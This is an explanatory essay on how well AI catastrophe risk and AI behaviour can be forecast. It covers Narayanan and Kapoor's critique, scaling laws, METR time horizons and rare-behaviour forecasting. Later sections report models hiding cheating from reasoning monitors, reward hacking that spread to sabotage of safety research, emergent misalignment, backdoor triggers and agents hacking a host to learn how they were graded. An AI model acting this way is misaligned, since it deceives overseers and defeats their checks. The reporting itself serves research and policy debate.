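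Forecasters who have neither past cases nor a theory must rely on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the probabilities of catastrophe given by a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer. One was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

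Carlsmith's six premises are a partial answer, since they show where his number comes from. But the number still rests on guesses. Someone could find his argument a good reason for concern without wanting a law to depend on which probability in his range of 1% to 40% is correct.

### Why a good track record would not settle it

People often trust forecasters whose earlier predictions came true, even when they can't explain a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Hardly anyone would believe it, because skill at predicting elections is no sign of skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is no sign of skill at predicting AI catastrophe either, and they add a mathematical argument that exaggerating rare dangers barely worsens a forecaster's score.

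Forecasting contests commonly use one of two scores. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score*, written here as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. On average, a forecaster does best under either score by reporting the true probability.

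Narayanan and Kapoor then imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%, and so gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The table shows their penalties for an event whose true probability is 0.5%.

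| Penalty | F says 0.5% | G says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, if the event doesn't happen | 0.000025 | 0.0001 |
| Brier, if it happens | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Brier, on average | 0.004975 | 0.005000 |
| Logarithmic, if the event doesn't happen | 0.0050 | 0.0101 |
| Logarithmic, if it happens | 5.30 | 4.61 |
| Logarithmic, on average | 0.0315 | 0.0330 |

F does better on average, but only just, and G does much better on the rare occasions when the event happens. To find out how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of the better overall score, Narayanan and Kapoor reason roughly as follows:

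1. The two forecasters behave differently only when the true probability is below 1%, which is one forecast in a hundred.
2. On those forecasts, F's average advantage is roughly the size of G's floor (0.01) under the logarithmic score, and roughly the floor squared (0.0001) under the Brier score.
3. Spread over all the forecasts, the advantage is a hundred times smaller, or about 0.0001 and 0.000001.
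4. Luck moves the penalty on a single forecast by about 0.3 either way. Averaging over many forecasts reduces this, but only in proportion to the square root of their number.
5. To get the effect of luck well below 0.0001, we have to divide 0.3 by about 10,000, which takes 10,000 squared, or 100 million, forecasts. Under the Brier score we have to divide it by about a million, which takes a trillion.

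The number grows so fast because a smaller floor affects fewer forecasts and makes less difference to each, and the square root amplifies both effects. With a floor of 0.1%, the logarithmic score would need 10,000 times as many forecasts and the Brier score a million times as many. These rough figures leave out constant factors. With the constants included, the scores would need about two billion and two trillion forecasts, respectively.

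But the calculation also assumes that F and G forecast different events, so one of them may have had luckier questions. In most tournaments everyone answers the same questions, so F and G would get identical penalties on 99 questions in a hundred, and luck on those would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, or about a thousand if the organisers asked only about events with a chance below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". In practice they are still right, because only 38 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers by mid-2025. Even a thousand questions about other rare events would not show who was good at judging AI, so their comparison with the aliens weakens the forecasts more than the mathematics does.

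### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are biased upwards. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and then spend their careers among others who agree. In the AI safety community, they say, a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. Many forecasters also have ties to effective altruism, whose members have long worried about AI. Future forecasts may stay close to the published medians, since tournaments on distant questions often reward participants for predicting each other's answers.

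They also blame the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens. A forecaster who is very unsure therefore has reason to lean towards the high end of her range. Suppose she thinks the risk lies somewhere between one in a million and 1%, with each tenfold step equally likely. Her middle guess is 1 in 10,000, but she gets the best expected score by reporting the average, which is about 1 in 900. She is not exaggerating, because the average is also the right figure for calculating an expected value, but a minister may mistake it for her middle guess.

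There are also reasons to expect underestimates. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this only in a footnote and set it aside, because they think people who want to restrict freedom should carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a debate about restrictions, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high overall. Superforecasters, whose figures Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, also underestimated AI's progress the most.

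On the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel suggests that AI may worry people so much largely because it is hard to analyse. When people first hear of a new danger, they might reasonably give it a 10% chance of ending in disaster, but expect that studying it properly would probably reassure them. For instance, they might see a 90% chance that study would lower the figure to 1% and a 10% chance that it would raise it to 91%. Climate scientists have been able to do much of this work, using tested models and evidence from past changes in temperature. Researchers on misaligned AI have mostly had analogies and abstract arguments, so they haven't had the chance to lower their first guess. Garfinkel doesn't think they are being irrational, since nobody can yet rule out that further study would raise the figure to 91%.

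### From a number to a law

A government that trusted these estimates could use them to calculate the expected harm and compare it with the cost of prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor think this use of the estimates is dangerous. Some people regard extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a very small chance of eternal happiness is worth more than any earthly sacrifice. The problem also arises with finite losses. A 1% chance of losing billions of lives is an expected loss of tens of millions, which might seem to justify stopping AI development altogether.

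How much an unreliable number matters depends on what it is used to justify. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The 0.1% is only a supposition, but even if the true figure were a thousand times smaller, they would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, a very good return for a small institute. A worldwide halt to AI would mean giving up so much more that an error of the same size could turn a good policy into a terrible one.

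Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is about legitimacy. They hold that in a liberal democracy the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing *open models*, which anyone can download and modify, it would owe an explanation to everyone who had hoped to use them. A forecaster's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe would not be enough, even if it were correct, unless the forecaster could explain it.

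The principle is a good reason to demand more than a number, but it protects only one group. People who might die in a catastrophe could also reasonably reject a policy that lets companies risk their lives, and governments owe them an explanation too. Governments often have to act when reasonable people disagree about a danger, and one way to make the decision legitimate is to pass an ordinary law after public debate. *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a public appeal from the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety, gave no probability. It called on the world to take the danger as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement but praise it for being blunt.

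### Policies for a wide range of risks

In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommended policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates of catastrophic risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight Institute, develops this idea. It treats AI as a technology that, like electricity, may transform society, but over decades and under human control. They argue that policymakers should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. For catastrophic risks they favour *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it can't foresee.

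Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples should appeal to almost anyone, such as early warning systems, reports of AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers, more research on risks, and better defences for software and against dangerous biological materials. But they also want to promote competition, including through open models, although they admit that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. This is doubtful by their own standard, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

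Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning one whose true probability might be zero and which further research could settle. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. They contrast this with the risk of nuclear war, which more observations are unlikely to settle. The distinction is useful mainly because it shows where research can help. It doesn't make the risk smaller in the meantime, and anyone who had to decide what to do about YR4 before the new measurements should have used the 2% estimate.

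Their later essays are more specific about government power. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They mostly discuss misuse, such as cyberattacks. They accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but doubt that it would keep working, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

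In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan turned to cases where AI systems escape their operators' control. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a test got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. Kapoor and Narayanan present their view as a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), they want alignment work to continue but don't think it can make AI safe by itself. They would add restrictions on what agents can reach, human oversight, AI tools for defenders, and plans for recovering from attacks.

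### Declining to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A reader of the 2024 essay asked how anyone can know that restrictions would raise this risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader liked policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

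Narayanan and Kapoor have since given reasons for their claim that restrictions would probably do harm. If only a few companies may build powerful AI, many products will depend on the same models, so a single flaw or theft could do damage across all of them, and fewer outside researchers will be able to study the models. These reasons are sensible, but they concern an unprecedented policy, and no reference class or tested theory supports them. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same kind of evidence inadequate when it is used to argue that AI could be catastrophic. In 2025 they conceded that it is uncertain whether the various policies, including doing nothing, would help or harm. That concession fits their general position better than their claim about restrictions does.

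Carlsmith replies to agnostics that ignoring AI risk is also a bet. This applies to governments that decline to estimate the risk, and we can sometimes infer a probability from their decisions. Suppose a restriction would cost $100 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. A government that rejects it purely because of the cost is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 0.2%. If the government has other reasons, such as a belief that the restriction would not work or would violate people's rights, its view of the risk is harder to infer. But if the risk is part of the reason, critics can fairly ask how large the government thinks it is.

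When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. That puts their threshold for optimism at around 0.015%. The threshold isn't their estimate of the risk, but it suggests that they also find such numbers useful for explaining what they mean.

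Nuclear war is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and it took place before any other country had them. Analysts nevertheless estimate the chance of another nuclear war, and Narayanan and Kapoor use 10% in a decade as an example of such an estimate without calling it meaningless. They could answer that the weapons exist, that several crises have nearly led to their use, and that we know roughly what the weapons would do. Nuclear estimates are better supported than AI estimates, but the difference is one of degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say about reference classes. It supports giving AI estimates less weight rather than none.

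Narayanan and Kapoor also use past technologies as a guide when they predict that AI will spread slowly. They acknowledge assuming that AI is similar enough to past technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual impacts don't justify treating AI as continuous with earlier inventions, though its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. Electricity is a reasonable guide to how long factories take to reorganise, but a poor one to whether a system might deceive its operators, because electric motors can't deceive anyone.

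Some of this dispute comes from different habits of reasoning. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argues in his 2024 essay *Why I'm Not a Bayesian* that much human knowledge consists of partly true models, and that assigning probabilities to statements that must be either true or false captures this knowledge poorly. People who think in models may find a request for their probability of doom almost meaningless, because they would first want to know which model of AI's development the question assumes. People used to probabilities often take a refusal to answer as evasion, or as a disguised claim that the risk is tiny. To answer each other better, forecasters could say what evidence would change their numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor could say how confident they are that their model of slow, controllable progress is right.

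### Research and coercion

Most of this argument concerns coercive policy. Nobody loses any freedom when a company tests its models for deception or a university studies how they work, so such work needs no special justification. Taxpayers do pay for public research, but governments fund many projects with uncertain results, and Narayanan and Kapoor want them to spend more on AI risks. "We are not against model alignment," they write in *AI as Normal Technology*, and they regard deceptive AI as an important engineering problem. They add that alignment can't prevent most misuse, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

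Their argument does affect how much funding alignment research should get. Someone who says that it deserves more money than preventing pandemics, because AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, is relying on the number in the way they criticise. The same is true of using such an estimate to choose between alignment research and the defences they prefer. A reasonable person can fund all of these without trusting any particular estimate, but can't use the estimates to rank them precisely.

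Even if an estimate of the risk were reliable, policymakers would also need to know how much a measure would change it, as another reader of the 2024 essay pointed out. For asteroids, we can estimate the danger if nobody does anything, and then how much a plan to deflect them would reduce it. We have no such baseline for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. An estimated 10% chance of doom may therefore already assume a great deal of alignment work, and we can't use it to work out how much the next project would help.

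## What experiments show about predicting how AI models behave

Researchers can test predictions about current and upcoming AI models, although they can't experiment on a superintelligence. Some of these predictions have been very accurate and others have failed badly, depending largely on what researchers were trying to predict.

### Scaling laws

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers turn these probabilities into a score. If the text is "I really like chocolate", they look up the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words. They do this for every token in a long text, then average the negative natural logarithms of the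 probabilities to get the model's *loss*, or log-perplexity. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99, while at 50% the loss would be 0.69.

Loss falls in a regular way as developers build larger models and train them on more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred models:

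loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss only to 1.81. Other researchers later found errors in the fit and obtained somewhat different numbers, but the general shape of the curve stayed the same.

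According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), staff fitted a similar curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to accurately predict the model's final loss on the company's own code.

Scaling laws are conditional predictions of the kind Popper allowed. An engineer can use one to predict the loss from a given method, model size and amount of text, but not when her company will buy the chips or whether somebody will find a better method next year.

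### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

AI companies rarely publish their models' losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure of progress and released his own company's record. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI measured these on computer code, which is easier to predict than prose, so they are lower than DeepMind's. The three losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Nobody could guess from the last two percentages alone that GPT-4 was a good chatbot and that the later model could do mathematical research.

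Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the first line from February to November would have given a fall of less than 0.02, while the second line gives almost 0.12. Scaling laws would not have corrected the forecast, because they imply that loss should fall more and more slowly if computing power grows steadily and methods don't change.

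The break may have an ordinary explanation. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary research all at once, with plenty of spare computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of data. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If AI is now speeding up AI research, the fall could continue. The figures for 2027 should help to show which is happening, but under any of these explanations, a forecaster in January 2026 could not have predicted the break from the curve.

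Pretraining loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do, because companies train their models further with reinforcement learning after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, thinks loss is excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says one drawback of using it to set limits on AI development is that it omits reinforcement learning.

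Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's models became much more capable with little change in loss. In 2026 their loss dropped sharply, but two broad indices of capability continued much as before, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a long stretch of output.

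### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), measures an AI agent by the tasks it completes instead of the tokens it predicts. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to the agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's horizon is the human time at which its chance of success is 50%.

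The horizons have grown exponentially, but estimates of the growth rate have changed a good deal.

| Estimate published | Models and tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models from 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023, new set of tasks | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024, old set of tasks | 109 days (3.6 months) |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024, new set of tasks | 89 days (2.9 months) |
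| November 2026 | Recent models, harder tasks | About 3.6 months |

The three January figures come from METR (2026), which had enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. That change alone shortened the doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the gap between seven months and four or fewer is too large for the new tasks to explain. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, METR had already noted in 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024, though it had only six data points.

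In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons were doubling every seven months. At that rate, they would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but horizons did keep growing exponentially, and extending the trend would have underestimated the longest by a factor of nearly four.

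The time horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. In January, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at five hours and 20 minutes, with a range from under three hours to over 12. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for errors in task times. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is more stable because doubling METR's time for every task would double every horizon without changing the growth rate.

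A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes about half the time. This also can't be used to predict which tasks the model will fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

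The forecasts also become less reliable away from tasks that a computer can mark. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written software changes that passed the automatic tests on a popular benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with figures from inside AI companies, both at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is partly unfair to METR, which warns that its tasks are much tidier than real jobs, but it's a fair criticism of anyone who reads the trend as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers.

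METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness matters especially for alignment, because companies that hope AI will help align its successors need it to be good at work like this, where answers can't be checked automatically. If AI keeps improving faster at programming than at judgement, it will do more to speed up building stronger systems than studying whether they are safe.

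### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and large models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. For example, the scores of GPT-3 models on adding three-digit numbers stayed near zero as OpenAI trained larger versions, then rose sharply. The finding alarmed people who worried about AI because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

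Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If the model's mistakes are independent, steady improvement on each token looks like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
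|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Scoring answers without partial credit can make a model's gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities on a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

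The statistical argument is correct, but the result is less reassuring than it may seem. A partly correct answer is often useless in practice. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number can go to the wrong person. A smooth curve also helps with prediction only if someone has thought to measure the right thing beforehand, so a company that never tests for an ability can be surprised by it even if it grew gradually.

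OpenAI found some of GPT-4's abilities easier to predict than others. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, it predicted quite well how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming exercises. Another task tested whether a model could judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 did well.

A model's average score across many tasks is easier to forecast than its score on a single task. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen used smaller models to forecast the scores of models trained with ten times as much computation. His forecasts of the average score on a collection of hard tasks were off by six percentage points, while his forecasts for individual tasks were off by 18, because errors on separate tasks partly cancel out in an average.

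In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalyzed earlier results and found that performance improved along a predictable line in only 39% of cases. In the rest, it jumped, got worse, went up and down or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also change the pattern completely. Better methods might make some of the other 61% predictable, but a developer can't tell in advance whether a newly important ability will improve predictably.

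Training after pretraining makes such forecasts harder still. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, from the end of November 2026, compared models that anyone can download. Among those with equal pretraining loss, scores on a general capability index rose over time about half as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A table matching losses to abilities would therefore go out of date within a year or two. When OpenAI released its losses, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

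Even measures of general progress can show different trends. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time companies began training models to reason at length. The fourth, based on unusual programming problems, showed no change in pace. Models had only five attempts and no outside tools on those problems, and companies had not been training them for those conditions.

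*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), lists unpredictability among the things that make every other AI risk worse, because safety measures lag behind if abilities arrive sooner than experts expect. The evidence supports this for specific abilities, but the direction of overall progress has been predictable for years, so there has been less excuse for safety measures to lag behind it.

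### Forecasting behaviour that almost never happens

A company may test a model on a few thousand questions and then release it to people who ask billions. A dangerous answer that never came up in testing could then come up every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict such answers from a small test. Their method works roughly like this:

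1. Choose a harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and a sample of questions that might produce it.
2. For each question, estimate the probability of the harmful answer. Researchers can sometimes calculate this from the model's own token probabilities, so they can detect a chance of one in a million without asking a million times.
3. Look at the questions with the highest probabilities, and see how the worst one gets worse as the sample grows.
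4. Extend the pattern to the number of questions that users will ask.

Statisticians use similar methods to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a century of records. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million (10^-6) chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10^-4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

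| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 |

A tester who had only averaged the first 1,000 results would have thought the model very safe. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against samples up to 1,000 times the size of the original, and 86% of their forecasts for the riskiest question were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help a company decide whether a model needs more work before release, though not to set insurance premiums.

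This is one of the most encouraging results for alignment work, because it directly concerns harmful behaviour and the researchers could measure their error. But it depends on users asking the same kinds of question as the testers did. That condition fails when someone invents a new way around a model's safeguards, or when the model's owner turns it from a chatbot into an agent with access to a bank account.

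### The model that learned more than insecure code

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI, and almost nobody would have expected the experiment to matter much.

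The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight hand-picked questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders and gave bored users dangerous suggestions. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, and that figure is a better guide to how the model usually behaved.

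Two comparison models help explain the result. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for insecure code to teach a computer security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. So the flawed code was not enough by itself, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant was apparently deceiving the user.

Because people often say afterwards that they saw a result coming, Betley's team surveyed other researchers before publishing. The team mixed the real results into a long list of possible ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. They did not give probabilities, so we can't calculate how wrong they were, but few experiments in this field have such good evidence that specialists did not expect the outcome.

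Researchers who had failed to predict Betley's result could, within a year, predict and largely prevent a related one. Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. One would expect this from Betley's security-class result, because in both cases the model had no reason to connect the bad code with a bad character.

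### A failure that people saw coming

Other failures have happened much as theorists predicted. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues warned that systems trained with rewards would find ways to earn them without doing what their designers wanted. The boat that circled to collect points was an early example.

In 2025 OpenAI tested a version of Carlsmith's worry that penalising lies may only teach concealment. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues studied a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model sometimes wrote openly about cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to leave them out and kept cheating. They advised developers not to train models this way.

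Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An engineer who counted only the shortcuts discussed openly would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

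People had predicted the direction of the change, the reason for it and the mistaken conclusion someone might draw, though no one had predicted the figure of 36.4%. These predictions were enough for engineers to act on. Google now cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

It is harder to say how much credit the wider theory deserves. The prediction that a trained system will exploit its rewards was not a bold one, since schools that reward test results get teaching to the test. Many people who doubt that AI will destroy humanity expected it too, so its success gives little reason to prefer either side. Theorists also described machines that follow instructions absurdly literally, but language models have mostly understood what people mean, as Thorstad found when he asked one about curing cancer. In Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon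 did not sabotage safety monitoring even when the testers gave it tempting opportunities, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

### From today's models to much stronger ones

METR weighed evidence of this sort when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

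An AI system may be safe now because it is too limited to do serious harm, but that doesn't show how it would behave if it were more capable. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, and any safety argument that relies on limited ability will need to be rechecked every few months.

Good behaviour in tests is only limited evidence of how a model will behave in use. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 trials of that kind. An agent that performs a million tasks a day could still misbehave hundreds of times a day. The tester also has to assume that the model treats real tasks as it treats tests. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use, so testers might miss dangerous abilities. In November,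 according to METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit and colleagues examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait.

Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions too, but only when they included that phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have thought the model was normal.

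A system far more capable than today's could face a situation that no current model has faced, where an attempt to take control would probably succeed. As Bostrom pointed out, a system with hostile aims may cooperate for as long as cooperating serves those aims, so good behaviour now can't show what it would do in that situation, however many times we repeat the test. Researchers can trick a model into thinking it has a chance to take control, but cleverer models are harder to fool.

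Experiments can still refute general claims about training. Google's accident showed that penalising a model's stated intention to cheat does not reliably stop the cheating. By changing one thing at a time, researchers can also find out which training methods make a failure more or less common, as MacDiarmid's team did. They can repeat such experiments on a series of stronger models to see whether a remedy is becoming less effective. They can do all this without knowing what a superintelligence would do, although applying the results to one requires increasing caution.

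The most accurate forecasts so far have been of quantities that change smoothly with scale. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with 10,000 times less compute because it knew what to measure and had a curve to extend. No existing measure of how well a system's goals match ours changes smoothly with scale. Until researchers have one, they can warn developers about particular ways alignment may fail, but they cannot say how often it will fail in a system much more capable than any they have tested.

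## Earlier technologies whose dangers were judged in advance

People have often had to decide about a technology before anyone could test its possible harms. Cowen's example, the printing press, turned out well on balance, but nobody had to decide whether to act on a specific scientific warning about it. Better evidence about whether to go ahead under uncertainty comes from cases where scientists warned of a danger in advance and someone had to respond.

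### A record that only survivors can keep

No technology has yet destroyed humanity, but if one had, nobody would be left to say so. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom point out that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived, however common catastrophes are.

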